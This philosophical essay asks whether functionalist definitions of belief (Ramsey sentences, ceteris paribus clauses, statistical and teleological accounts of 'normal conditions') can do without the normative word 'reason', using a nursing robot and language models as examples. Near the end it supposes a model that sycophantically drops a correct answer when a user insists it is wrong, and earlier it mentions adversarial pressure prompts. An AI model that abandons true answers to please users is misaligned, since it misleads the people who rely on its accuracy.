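Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a murder story. A detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X used to be Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names before, but by the end they understand them because they know what each of the three is supposed to have done. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

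Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) gives the general method, which has five steps:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T. For the mind, T consists of commonplaces about how mental states are related to what people perceive, to what they do and to one another.
2. Divide the words of T into *T-terms*, which are the ones to define, and *O-terms*, which are all the others.
3. Replace each T-term with a variable.
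4. Put "there are" in front. The result is the *Ramsey sentence*, which is true if something or other does everything that T describes.
5. Define each T-term as the name of whatever occupies its place.

The theory is T[t], where t stands for the T-terms. Its Ramsey sentence is ∃x T[x], where x stands for the variables that replace those terms and "∃" means "there is". Lewis adds that exactly one set of things must fit the theory. If none does, or if several do, the T-terms name nothing.

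He does not think anyone invented the word "belief" this way. He calls the story a myth, but a good one if our mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true.

### Three commonplaces about the robot

Suppose that T contains only these three commonplaces:

- If someone puts the pills in a place in front of the robot's camera, this causes the robot to believe that they are there.
- If the robot believes that the pills are in a place and wants the pills, this causes it to go to that place.
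- Once the robot believes that the pills are in a place, it goes on believing this unless there is reason for it to believe that they are somewhere else.

The T-terms are "believes" and "wants". Lewis treats belief as a single relation between a believer and what it believes, much as temperature relates an object to a number. One variable, X, can therefore cover beliefs about every place, and a second, Y, can stand for wanting the pills. On the resulting definition, a robot r believes that the pills are in the second drawer if and only if there are a relation X and a state Y such that, for every place p:

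- C₁: if someone puts the pills in p in front of r's camera, this causes r to bear X to p;
- C₂: if r bears X to p and is in Y, this causes r to go to p;
- C₃: once r bears X to p, it goes on doing so *unless there is reason for it to bear X to some other place*;

and r bears X to the second drawer. In symbols, with d₂ for the second drawer:

∃X ∃Y [C₁(X) & C₂(X, Y) & C₃(X) & X(r, d₂)]

The formula no longer contains "believes" or "wants", and it avoids circularity by introducing both states together. But it still contains "reason", because the method removes only the T-terms and "reason" is an O-term. Lewis requires only that people already understand the O-terms, not that the terms be about observation or that anyone be able to analyse them.

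Lewis's method is therefore a tool for reduction and does not by itself reword the commonplaces. Any normative word among T's O-terms will also appear in the definition, so the definition can avoid normative vocabulary only if somebody has already found a way to write the commonplaces without it.

Citing Lewis, Schwitzgebel holds that one could ideally eliminate all the terms for cognitive dispositions from his account of belief "en masse by Ramsification". Placeholders would replace them in a network described entirely by behaviour and conscious experience, or by behaviour alone in the case of belief*. But his exception for "new evidence" would remain, as would the ceteris paribus clause he attaches to every disposition.

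He also thinks that nobody can specify all the dispositions in a finite list, which makes the first step difficult. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* allows T to contain infinitely many sentences if the set is *decidable*, meaning a mechanical procedure could determine whether any given sentence belongs to it. Schwitzgebel relies on people's ability to recognise new dispositions as they come up. This ability might amount to a mechanical procedure, but nobody has written it down.

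### Leaving a hedge in T

The simplest way to remove "reason" is to rewrite the third commonplace as "other things being equal, the robot goes on believing this". A tester then has to decide what the other things are. If they include the absence of any reason to think otherwise, the commonplace still depends on the norm without stating it. If they include the absence of anything that would change the robot's mind, the commonplace is true of every robot.

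Lewis suggests a form for the commonplaces that contains no "unless". In this form, someone in a certain combination of mental states who receives a certain stimulus *tends, with a certain probability,* to go into certain other states and respond in certain ways. This uses no normative words, but it leaves the combinations, stimuli and probabilities unspecified. Specifying them for the robot would mean completing the table of liars and porters, with a probability in every row.

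In later work Lewis defined a mental state by its *typical* causal role. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that this allows for two kinds of exception. A state may lack its usual effects on some occasions, and in a few individuals it may hardly ever have them. The definition depends on the role that the state normally plays across the individual's kind. It therefore gives the right answer about a robot whose wheel has seized for good, where the hedge "consistently" gave the wrong one. The robot can believe that the pills are in the second drawer, provided that its internal state typically sends robots of its model there.

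In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes a case in which even the typical member of a kind does nothing. Surgeons remove people's brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio. Accidents sometimes destroy the body, leaving a brain that presumably still has beliefs but can no longer move anything. Block points out that most brains could end up this way. Sydney Shoemaker replied that a state counts as a belief if it would play the right role once the brain were attached to a working body, without changing the brain's internal structure. Block finds the reply promising but objects that we cannot tell by common sense which changes are internal.

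The distinction is sometimes easier to draw for a language model. An engineer can delete the instruction to play a medieval physician, or connect the model to a robot's wheels, without altering its weights, so a functionalist can treat the instruction as outside the belief. If the engineer has to retrain the model before it will deny that bleeding cures fevers, it is much less clear that the model had the belief all along.

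Neither typical roles nor Shoemaker's reply helps with evidence. A robot typically changes its mind when a nurse tells it that the pills have moved, so T must include what typically changes a robot's mind. But if a design flaw made every robot of this model lose track of the pills whenever a trolley squeaked, losing track would be typical too, and a definition in terms of typical roles could not distinguish it from learning.

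### Letting most of T suffice

Lewis expected some of the commonplaces to be false. His remedy was to replace the conjunction of all of them with "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them". If "most" means at least two out of three, the robot's theory becomes:

(C₁ & C₂) or (C₁ & C₃) or (C₂ & C₃)

The formula grows quickly. With twenty commonplaces and a threshold of eleven, there are 167,960 ways to choose the eleven. But its length does not matter much, because "at least eleven of these" is a good short description.

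This seems to make the clause unnecessary. Suppose the third commonplace is the unqualified, false claim that a robot never changes its mind about where the pills are. A robot that changes its mind when nurses correct it violates this claim but satisfies the other two commonplaces, so it still counts as a believer.

Unfortunately, a robot whose record of the pills' location changes at random every few minutes also passes, because it satisfies C₁ and C₂ and the weakened theory places no condition on why a robot violates C₃. A third robot, with no working camera, rolls to the second drawer whenever it wants the pills, no matter where they are. It passes too, because it violates only C₁. Lewis introduced "most" to allow for mistakes in the theory, so it is not surprising that it distinguishes poorly between good and bad reasons for changing one's mind.

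A functionalist can respond by making some commonplaces compulsory. Lewis considers this for the claim that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are. He says that if this commonplace were important enough, states that violated it would not even come *near* to fitting common-sense psychology, but he does not commit himself on whether it is that important. He thinks the notion of coming near to fitting a theory is easy to understand but "hard to analyze". *How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests finding a slightly weaker theory that is true of exactly the near misses, and using that as T. But whoever wrote this weaker theory for the robot would have to specify which changes of mind the theory permits, which is what the clause was meant to do.

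Somebody must therefore judge which failures matter. That judgement could be purely practical, as when a hospital cares more about whether a robot reaches the pills than whether it can say where they are. But if somebody tolerates one robot's changes and not another's because the first robot's were *justified*, the norm has moved from the theory to the choice of a threshold.

Block adds that "most" can make it harder to tell mental states apart, because two different states may fit most of the same commonplaces. Believing and pretending are an example. During a hospital drill, a robot may go to the second drawer, announce that the pills are there and ask for the key, while its records show that they are in the cupboard. The clearest difference from belief is that a message about the real pills does not end the pretence. A functionalist should therefore make the commonplace about evidence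 optional only after most others.

### A variable for "reason"

If variables can replace "believes" and "wants", perhaps one can replace "reason" too. There is a precedent in ethics in *Moral Functionalism*, where Jackson and Pettit propose that moral words get their meaning from their roles in "folk morality", the moral theory that ordinary people share. On their view, an act is right if it has whatever property plays the role of rightness in that theory. As van Roojen explains in *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit*, folk morality includes claims about how moral properties are related to one another, to plain facts and to motivation. One joins these claims together, replaces each evaluative word with its own variable, and defines the moral properties as whatever satisfies the result.

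For the robot, the third commonplace becomes:

- C₃: once r bears X to p, it goes on doing so unless something happens that bears R to some other place.

R is a variable for the relation between an event and a place when the event is a reason to believe that the pills are there. If we put "there is a relation R" at the front, the formula contains no normative words.

However, C₃ now excludes almost nothing. For any robot, we can let R hold between an event and a place whenever the event makes the robot switch to that place. A nurse's message then bears R to the cupboard, but so does a memory fault that changes the record to "cupboard", or a question in capital letters if the robot reacts to it. C₃ is therefore true of every robot whose changes of mind have causes. With the variable, any cause counts as a reason, which was too broad a reading of "evidence".

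In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a general form of this objection against Bertrand Russell, who had suggested that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman pointed out that if there are enough things, there is always *some* relation that arranges them in any given structure. For example, if we are told only that some relation arranges a hospital's twelve nurses in a line, we learn nothing except that there are twelve of them.

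The problem is serious because R has so many candidates. Eight kinds of event and two places make sixteen pairs, and R may hold or not hold of each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations. A further commonplace that settles one pair, such as "a nurse's report that the pills are in the cupboard is a reason to believe that they are there", halves the number. Sixteen such commonplaces would leave only one relation, but they would amount to a complete list of what counts as a reason. To do better than the list, a functionalist needs general commonplaces about reasons that each settle many pairs.

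*How to Define Theoretical Terms* contains a partial defence, in reply to John Winnie's proof that more than one set of things always fits a scientific theory. Lewis answers that most of Winnie's alternatives work only by changing what O-terms such as "bigger than" apply to. He insists that O-terms keep their ordinary meaning, even when they apply to the things a theory introduces. "Causes" is an O-term in the robot's theory, so X and Y must really make the robot move, which rules out arbitrary sets. This answer works well for belief and desire but helps little with R, since memory faults really do cause robots to change their minds.

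One could also require R to be a reasonably natural relation rather than an arbitrary collection of pairs. But the only natural class that a liar's record and a camera's slow clock seem to share is the class of reasons for doubt.

Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, makes a related objection to Jackson's version of moral functionalism. If folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it, it may also be weak enough for several things to satisfy it. On Lewis's rule, the words that a theory defines together name nothing if more than one set of things fits. So if two relations fitted the role of "reason" equally well, "believes" would name nothing either, even if X and Y fitted perfectly. A functionalist could drop the rule and require only that *some* R fits, as in the robot's formula, but then the relation that includes memory faults is good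 enough.

Jackson has another argument that plain facts are enough for ethics. In a passage that Brandom quotes in his course notes, Jackson considers all the possible worlds in which some ethical sentence is true and supposes that we describe each one completely in non-ethical terms. If worlds that are alike in every non-ethical way are also alike ethically, the ethical sentence is equivalent to all these descriptions joined by "or". The same argument works for reasons if situations that are alike in all other respects cannot differ in what the robot has reason to believe. That would be a success for the project about the facts, but the rewording it gives us is an infinite list that no tester could use.

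Another, smaller problem is that replacing normative words with variables may leave a hedge that still has to be explained. In one of van Roojen's examples, a fair outcome is "ceteris paribus" better than an unfair one, and replacing "fair" and "better" leaves "ceteris paribus" in place. The same would happen if "reason" were replaced in a commonplace such as "other things being equal, a robot that notices a reason to believe something comes to believe it".

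### Too much detail or too little

A functionalist could try to avoid these difficulties by adding much more to T. Block argues that this leads to a dilemma between a *chauvinist* theory, which denies mental states to things that have them, and a *liberal* one, which attributes them to things that lack them. He doubts that functionalists can avoid both faults.

On the chauvinist side, suppose T includes everything that scientific psychology discovers about people. Block imagines Martians who read our novels, enjoy our films, trade with us and write for philosophy journals, but whose minds work very differently. They might, for example, store more and compute less, or reason from many axioms with few rules. A T based on human psychology would imply that these Martians have no beliefs.

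On the liberal side, suppose T describes only a pattern of states, inputs and outputs, without specifying what any of them are. A rich enthusiast could then take control of Bolivia's economy and manipulate its credits and debits until they followed the same pattern as a person's mental states. Block thinks the economy would obviously still have no mind.

Language models illustrate both sides of the dilemma. If T describes inputs as light entering the eyes and outputs as movements of the arms and legs, a text-only model has no beliefs, however well it reasons. If T requires only inputs and outputs of some kind, the model may count as having beliefs, but so may Bolivia's economy. Describing inputs and outputs as strings of text would include the model but exclude people who cannot read. A functionalist could join the descriptions with "or", adding an entry for each kind of believer. But Block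 objects that such a list would not show what the believers have in common, and would omit possible believers that never exist.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), who are not functionalists, raise a similar worry about chauvinism in *Going Whole Hog*. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we cannot remember everything that happened 742 days ago. They argue that it is just as unfair to judge language models by what humans are good at, and that poor performance is not evidence that a system lacks a mind. Children, they note, make things up and give irrelevant answers, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts. This is a good argument against building human strengths into T. But the criterion would be empty if no failure could ever count against a system. A child's lapses are easy to excuse because so much else that the child does makes sense as the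 behaviour of a believer.

The dilemma is less severe for belief than for conscious experience. Block's most famous example is a body controlled by a crowd of little men, each following one simple rule. He doubts that such a body would feel anything, but he grants that if every true theory of human psychology applied to it, there would be good reason to credit it with states such as remembering. He also finds it hard to see how two people could be functionally alike if one believed p and denied q while the other did the opposite. Since attributing belief* involves no claim about consciousness, a defender of belief* can accept some of the cases that Block finds absurd.

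Anyone who only wants to reword the criterion can also describe inputs and outputs in mental words, which Block's functionalists must avoid. The rewording can include "is told that the pills have moved" and "answers the question", which apply equally well to a nurse, a robot and a text-only model.

But the evidence exception faces the same dilemma. A detailed account of how people revise their beliefs would include forgetting, and a model that revised its answers differently might not match it. An account that required only that believers change their minds in response to something would include the robot that reacts to capital letters. The word "reason" avoids both problems, because a smell can be a reason for a dog and a pasted news report can be a reason for a language model. A replacement has to be equally general without covering everything that causes a change.

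### Belief between evidence and action

Glüer and Wikforss defend the most direct functionalist answer in *Aiming at Truth* (*Teorema*, 2013). They suggest that we can characterise belief wholly by its causal role, without adding a norm. On the input side, belief responds to evidence. On the output side, it leads to actions and, together with other beliefs, to further beliefs.

Their main difficulty is what they call the *extension problem*. A definition that requires every belief to respond to evidence would exclude beliefs people hold because they would like them to be true, as well as some paranoid beliefs that seem to survive any amount of evidence against them.

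Normativists about belief have a simple solution, which is that a belief *ought* to respond to evidence, whether or not it does. *Teleofunctionalists*, who explain mental states by what they are for, have another. David Velleman, for example, holds that a belief is a state regulated by mechanisms whose purpose is to track the truth, even if something prevents them from doing so. Glüer and Wikforss object that both solutions allow what a belief is to come too far apart from what it does, and they use two imaginary people to show this:

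- *Swampman* comes into existence by accident but behaves exactly like an ordinary person. None of his mechanisms has a purpose, because nothing designed or selected them, so a teleofunctionalist must deny that he believes anything.
- The *wild man* has states that have no connection with evidence or with one another, and that do not make sense of his actions. If all that matters is how these states ought to behave, a normativist must allow that they could be beliefs.

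Many normativists would reply that beliefs must also respond to evidence *by and large*, which excludes the wild man. Glüer and Wikforss answer that the norm is then redundant, because how a state actually responds to evidence is enough to distinguish belief from other states. They also claim that normativists must deny that swampman has beliefs, because no norm guides him. This is less convincing, since a normativist could hold that anyone who responds to evidence as we do is subject to the same norms. But if the norms apply to swampman *because* of how he responds, that supports the charge of redundancy.

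Glüer and Wikforss are also right that pretending has a different causal role from believing. Velleman thinks that a child who imagines that a chair is a pail of water is in a state that moves her as a belief would, but they point out that she does not expect the chair to contain anything wet. What we imagine stays largely isolated from our other conclusions instead of combining with them as beliefs do. A tester could look for the same isolation in a robot during a drill by checking whether it updates the hospital's stock records to match what it has been announcing.

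The redundancy argument is about whether belief requires a norm, and it does not settle how to word the criterion. "By and large" is another hedge, and "evidence" is one of the words that anyone rewording the criterion has to explain. Glüer and Wikforss explicitly decline to give a precise account, but they offer a sense of "reason" that is not obviously normative. One state provides a reason for another if there is a valid inference from the content of the first to the content of the second. If the robot believes that the pills are either in the drawer or in the cupboard, and then learns that they are not in the drawer, it follows by logic alone that they are in the cupboard.

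Most reasons are weaker than this. A nurse's report does not logically imply that the pills have moved, because she could be mistaken. The inference becomes valid if the robot also believes whatever she says is true. But a robot that believes pills move whenever it rains can validly infer from the rain that they have moved, so this version still admits the robot that treats the weather as evidence. Glüer and Wikforss also allow for "material" inferences, which depend on what the sentences are about and not only on their logical form. These would cover the nurse's report, but then somebody has to determine which material inferences are good.

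Lewis's own theory, as Elliott reconstructs it, is more exact. It represents a system of beliefs and desires by a probability function P and a utility function U, which measures how desirable each possible outcome is. A state counts as the system ⟨P, U⟩ only if learning any piece of evidence e puts its owner into a state that counts as

⟨P( · | e), U⟩

and its owner then acts in the way that has the highest expected utility according to the new probabilities. Elliott stresses that this is a simplified model, and that Lewis expected real people to match it only roughly.

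This definition doesn't require a belief to last, so it doesn't need the evidence exception to excuse a change of mind. It requires the belief to change in a particular pattern. If the nurse's message lowers the probability that the pills are in the second drawer from 0.9 to 0.23, a robot that wants the pills should now go to the cupboard, where "should" means only that the definition predicts it. If a memory fault changes the robot's record, the change does not fit the pattern.

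This is the best functional replacement for the clause so far, but it too admits the robot that treats everything as a sign of where the pills are. Some probability function makes rain, coats and the number of letters in a word all relevant to where the pills are, and the robot may follow it perfectly. Lewis knew that many assignments of beliefs and desires could fit the same causal roles, so he added *principles of humanity*, which favour attitudes that we would consider reasonable for someone with the subject's history. They create a presumption against attributing a basic desire for a saucer of mud, for instance, or bizarre assumptions about what is evidence for what.

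"Reasonable" is a normative word, but Lewis wrote in a 1993 letter that in common-sense psychology we first draw a "(descriptive!)" distinction between more and less rational behaviour, and then predict that people will be moderately rational. Predicting this is not telling anyone to be rational, just as predicting that most drivers will keep to the speed limit is not telling anyone to slow down. In Laurier's terms, the prediction has no normative force. Whether it has a normative subject-matter depends on whether we can draw Lewis's distinction without the concept of what someone ought to think.

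One way to do so is to replace "reasonable" with "close to what most people would find plausible". What most people find plausible is a statistical fact, and this criterion excludes the robot that consults the weather. But it would also count against a system that had discovered a real connection most people found absurd. If rain did delay the hospital's deliveries, and the robot had worked this out before anyone else, its best-supported belief would count under the definition as a sign that we had misinterpreted the robot.

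## Can "normal conditions" be defined by causes, statistics or function?

Comparing a robot with what most people find plausible penalises a robot that knows something they don't. A functionalist might do better to ask what the robot itself would do in *normal conditions*. On this criterion, the robot believes the pills are in the second drawer if it would normally go there, say they are there and draw further conclusions from their being there. Schwitzgebel's explanation of "ceteris paribus" already uses the word "normal", which need not be normative. An engineer may use it to mean that nothing is interfering, a statistician that something happens often, and a biologist that an organ is doing what it evolved to do.

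### Why "fragile" needs a hedge too

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally hold that even a definition of "fragile" must contain a ceteris paribus clause, at least implicitly. A fragile thing is one that would break if struck *in standard conditions*. These exclude packing material that masks a glass's fragility (Alexander Bird calls such things antidotes), as well as conditions in which something sturdy would break. In one example, a man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish would break if struck, but not because it is fragile. Similarly, a visitor who steers the nursing robot to the second drawer by remote control makes it act as if it had a belief that it may not have.

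Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) sets out in full his repair for the problem of finks, which remove a disposition just as it is tested. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who will cast a spell to toughen a particular glass the moment anything strikes it. The glass is otherwise exactly like others from its production line, so Lewis thinks it is just as fragile, although it would survive the blow. On his analysis, an object x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together cause r. They must also be the complete cause, as far as x's intrinsic properties are concerned. The sorcerer's glass has the right molecular structure and would break if it kept that structure when struck, so it is fragile on this analysis.

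Finding a shorter hedge that serves the same purpose is harder than it looks. C. B. Martin had warned that "ceteris paribus" would make the analysis circular, because the things we want to keep equal are the glass's dispositions. Lewis considered keeping all of the glass's intrinsic properties equal instead, but then the glass could not bend, vibrate or crack when struck, so it would not break. Similarly, a robot whose internal state had to stay the same could not even register the question about the pills.

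Lewis would handle masks by describing the stimulus more fully. A poison is a substance that kills people who swallow it *without its antidote*, and he thinks this correction concerns the word "poison", not dispositions in general. A tester could likewise consider what the robot says to people it has not been ordered to hide the pills from.

None of these hedges shows that glass or poison is subject to norms, so a hedge alone cannot show that belief is. This reply works well for cases of interference. A seized wheel masks the robot's disposition to go to the drawer, and a device that wiped the robot's memory whenever anybody asked about the pills would be a fink.

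The reply is weaker for evidence exceptions, because glass does not respond to evidence. Heating a new glass joint and cooling it slowly makes it less fragile, but glass cannot have a good or bad reason for becoming tougher. On Lewis's analysis, a robot that hears from the nurse and a robot whose record is corrupted both lose the property B that made them say "second drawer". The analysis correctly implies that both had the disposition until then. But a robot whose record changes every time a trolley squeaks also gains and loses dispositions in the same way. If a belief has to last, the criterion must treat the nurse's report differently from the squeaks, and fragility gives no example of how to do that.

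### Exceptions with a cause of their own

Philosophers of science have tried to define similar hedges for the laws of psychology and economics. For example, people who want something and believe that a certain action is the best way to get it will generally try to take that action. *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* points out that they won't if they hate the consequences more than they want the thing, think they are incapable of the action, get distracted or have a severe brain haemorrhage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma for such laws. They are false without a hedge, but with the hedge "if nothing interferes" they seem to mean only that something will happen unless it doesn't.

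Jerry Fodor proposed a causal solution. Suppose that an electrical state, R, realises the robot's belief about the drawer and its desire for the pills. R alone will not move the robot, which also needs a charged battery, a working wheel and a clear path. Fodor calls a condition C a *completer* for R if R and C together guarantee the action but neither does alone. "Other things being equal, the robot goes to the second drawer" then means, roughly, that there is a completer for R.

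This seems to exclude the brick that would fetch the pills if it had wheels, motors and a processor. Those parts could fetch the pills without the brick, so they are not a completer for any state of the brick. But an engineer could build a cart that drives to the second drawer only when it detects the weight of a brick. The brick's weight and the cart would then be jointly sufficient for the trip, though neither would be sufficient alone. Fodor could reply that the brick's weight does not realise a belief. He was entitled to assume that because he was explaining laws about beliefs, but a criterion for belief has to determine which states are beliefs.

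Stephen Schiffer raised a different problem. The same belief can have very different physical realisers, and some of them may have no completer for a particular action. Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, explains Fodor's answer that such a state still counts if it has completers for many other laws about the same belief. For example, a state that could never make a robot speak might still be a belief if it guided the robot's movements and inferences. But this answer is too permissive. As Peter Mott pointed out, it makes "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt" true, because the states that realise thirst have completers for many other laws about thirst.

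One can block this example by also requiring that sufficiently many realisers of thirst have completers for eating salt. But Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, share the worry that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "ceteris paribus". As with "most of T", somebody still has to decide how many are enough.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque, because someone who uses the clause promises to explain each exception when it turns up, by citing a factor that also explains something else. If a seized wheel kept the robot from reaching the drawer, it also explains why the robot smells of burning and turns in circles, so citing the wheel keeps the promise. Blaming a gremlin doesn't keep it, because the gremlin explains nothing else.

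Earman and Roberts showed that this condition is too easy to meet. Consider the claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts about the sphere, such as how it responds to heat. The claim therefore meets the condition, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. In Fischer Servi's psychological example, the condition would make it true that, other things being equal, Bob will get cancer if he is depressed.

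The result is even worse for a criterion of belief. Suppose a robot thinks the pills are in the cupboard and says so. It doesn't say "second drawer" because its record reads "cupboard", and the record also explains why it goes to the cupboard. Pietroski and Rey's condition therefore excuses the failure, and the robot counts as disposed, other things being equal, to say "second drawer". Any robot would likewise count as disposed to say that the pills were anywhere at all, provided that something in its memory explained why it said something else.

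Earman and Roberts think the condition must require a law's first part to be relevant to its second, but they suspect that nobody can define this relevance without already understanding ceteris paribus laws. Fischer Servi considers requiring that the first part and the interfering factor jointly cause the failure. This would exclude too much, since a stroke can stop people from acting whatever they want, and a flat battery stops a robot wherever it thinks the pills are.

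If the tester can modify the robot, it is simpler to remove the factor that explains the failure and see what happens. When an engineer frees the first robot's seized wheel, it goes to the second drawer. When she deletes the second robot's record that reads "cupboard", it says that it has no idea where the pills are. So only the first robot has the disposition. This is a good causal test for interference, and it uses no normative words.

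It does not help with evidence, because undoing either the nurse's message or the memory fault may bring back the old answer.

Marc Lange argued that scientists share a background understanding of what counts as interference with a law, and that no rule could make all of it explicit. Earman and Roberts answer that astrologers can say the same about "ceteris paribus, birth time determines personality characteristics". A scientific community might also quietly change what it counts as interference as new data come in. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) argue more generally that adding "ceteris paribus" to a testable claim can make it untestable. These objections count against Schwitzgebel's reliance on practised judgement, though less so if the experts write down which failures they will excuse before seeing the results.

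### How often is normal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Pietroski and Rey's account assumes every exception has a deterministic cause. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. If a model answers "Lyon" once in a hundred tries because of an unlucky draw, there may be no other explanation. Statistical accounts can allow for such exceptions. In one such account, "normally" means "with high probability".

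Manley and Wasserman (2008) give the best-developed statistical account of dispositions in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*. They propose that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in a suitable *proportion* of the possible cases of C. A glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the cases in which something strikes it, even though it would survive in others, such as those where packing material or a sorcerer protects it. The account allows for degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another. It also handles what they call Achilles' heels, such as a concrete block that would shatter only if something struck one exact spot. The account does not count the block as fragile. Similarly, a language model that denies a proposition P only after reading one peculiar string of characters may still be disposed to affirm P.

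Suppose that a model affirms P in 98% of plain questions, in 20% of prompts that ask it to play a role and in 40% of adversarial prompts, which somebody has written to push it into denying P. Two testers each use a thousand prompts, but in different mixtures (the figures are invented):

| Kind of prompt | Rate | First tester: prompts | Affirms P | Second tester: prompts | Affirms P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
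| Plain question | 98% | 700 | 686 | 300 | 294 |
| Role-play | 20% | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| Adversarial | 40% | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 766 (76.6%) | 1,000 | 494 (49.4%) |

If a suitable proportion is anything over half, the first tester concludes that the model is disposed to affirm P, and the second concludes that the same model isn't. By changing the mixture, a tester could get any result from 20% to 98%, so the account needs a way to justify one mixture over another.

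The testers could use the same mixture of prompts that users send. But then the model might lose its belief around Halloween, when more people ask it to play vampires, and regain it afterwards, without any change to its weights. Two identical copies of the model could also differ in what they believe because one is used in a school and the other in a computer game. That conflicts with Lewis's principle that exact duplicates governed by the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Manley and Wasserman let the speaker's context help determine which proportion is suitable, so they could say that the teacher and the gamer mean different things by "disposed", but then whether the model believes P would depend on who is asking.

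Another option is to give every possible prompt the same weight. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that each case in Manley and Wasserman's account must describe a situation completely. For a glass there are infinitely many such cases, which makes it hard to say what a proportion of them is. A language model has finitely many possible prompts, because it can read only a limited amount of text at once. But if its vocabulary has 100,000 word-pieces, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, prompts just ten pieces long. Almost all of them are gibberish, so equal weighting would mostly count the model's responses to gibberish, which are a poor guide to what it believes about Paris.

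Physics sometimes provides a weighting. Earman and Roberts think a hedged law makes a definite claim only if "most of the intended applications" has a definite sense, and that it clearly does in thermodynamics. Some arrangements of a gas's molecules would in principle make it violate the laws of thermodynamics, but statistical mechanics gives a natural measure of how rare those arrangements are. Nobody has a comparable theory for weighting the prompts an AI system might receive.

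The most sensible reason for giving plain questions more weight is that, in role-play, somebody has asked the model to pretend. This is the same as the interference exception for playing a part, and once the testers accept that exception, they can leave out the role-play prompts altogether. The exception then largely defines normal conditions, and the percentage only measures how steady the model is in the remaining cases.

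Adversarial prompts are harder to sort. Some only apply pressure ("I'll lose my job unless you deny P"), while others present arguments that P is false, and a model that gives way to a good argument is not being unsteady. Suppose the first tester adds 200 prompts that contain strong evidence against P. This model affirms P in only 20 of them. A second model, which behaves identically on the first thousand prompts, ignores the evidence and affirms P in 196. The totals are now:

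- (766 + 20) / 1,200 = 65.5% for the model that responds to evidence;
- (766 + 196) / 1,200 ≈ 80.2% for the model that ignores it.

The second model is more disposed to affirm P, but it would be strange to conclude that it is the better candidate for believing P. The tester can avoid this conclusion by separately counting the prompts that contain evidence, though the statistics do not identify those prompts.

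Random output causes another difficulty. If a model chooses its words at random, there may be no case in which it *would* affirm P, only cases in which it probably would. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it even though it *might* not display it when the stimulus occurs. A tester can average the model's probability of affirming P over many wordings of the question, but an average of 98% may describe two different models. One has a 98% chance of affirming P on every wording. The other always affirms P on 98 wordings out of 100 and never on the other two, which suggests that it misunderstands those two.

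### What is a language model for?

In biology, something can be normal without being common. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is their function. On Ruth Millikan's theory, an organ's function is, roughly, whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why organs of that kind survived and multiplied. Normal conditions are those in which the ancestors succeeded in doing it. This definition avoids the problem of weighting, because role-play could make up 99% of a model's work and still not be a normal condition for displaying its beliefs.

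In *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function*, Sullivan-Bissett (2014) applies a theory of this kind to belief. She argues that natural selection favoured the mechanisms that produce our beliefs because they produced true ones, so producing true beliefs is one of their functions. A defender of the robot's criterion could use this idea and write "unless the mechanism that keeps track of the pills changes its record *in performing its function*".

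This clause handles cases that defeated the earlier clauses. The mechanism performs its function when it updates the record because of what a nurse says, but not when a fault alters the record. If a design flaw makes every robot of this model lose track of the pills when a trolley squeaks, losing track is typical of these robots, but it is not what the mechanism is for. The robot that treats coats, weather and the number of letters in a word as signs of the pills' location also fails, unless responding to such things helped earlier robots find pills. The robot that worked out how rain delays deliveries passes, even though people find the connection absurd, if it used a learning mechanism whose function is to find real connections.

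For AI systems, the obvious source of functions is training. Training adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors, so a part of the model may be there because of what it contributed during training. This is similar enough to natural selection to justify attributing functions to such parts, but doing so has drawbacks.

One problem is that the clause doesn't apply to systems without the right history. The usual example is Swampman, who came into existence by accident, but there are more realistic ones. Engineers sometimes make a new model by averaging the weights of two trained models. Nobody has trained the new model, and it is unclear which functions it inherits from the original two. It would be odd to say that it has no beliefs but would gain them from a training run that left it unchanged.

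On Sullivan-Bissett's view, the essential feature of belief is how it motivates action, and its link to truth holds only for believers with a particular history. A system without that history could therefore still have beliefs, but we could not use its functions to decide which of its changes of mind were responses to evidence.

The other problem is that one model may have several functions. Developers typically train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and they may also reward it for solving problems with checkable answers. Suppose a user says "I'm sure you're wrong" without giving any argument, and the model drops a correct answer. The relevant mechanism has performed its function if that function is to please users, but has malfunctioned if its function is to represent the world accurately. The clause excuses the change in the first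 case but not in the second.

People have a similar problem. Sullivan-Bissett gives our belief-forming mechanisms a second function, producing beliefs that help the believer function effectively, whether or not they are true. A mechanism that keeps a seriously ill patient hopeful despite bad test results could be performing this function while failing at the one that concerns truth. We want the function that concerns truth for an evidence exception, and we can specify it without a normative word if truth is not a normative notion.

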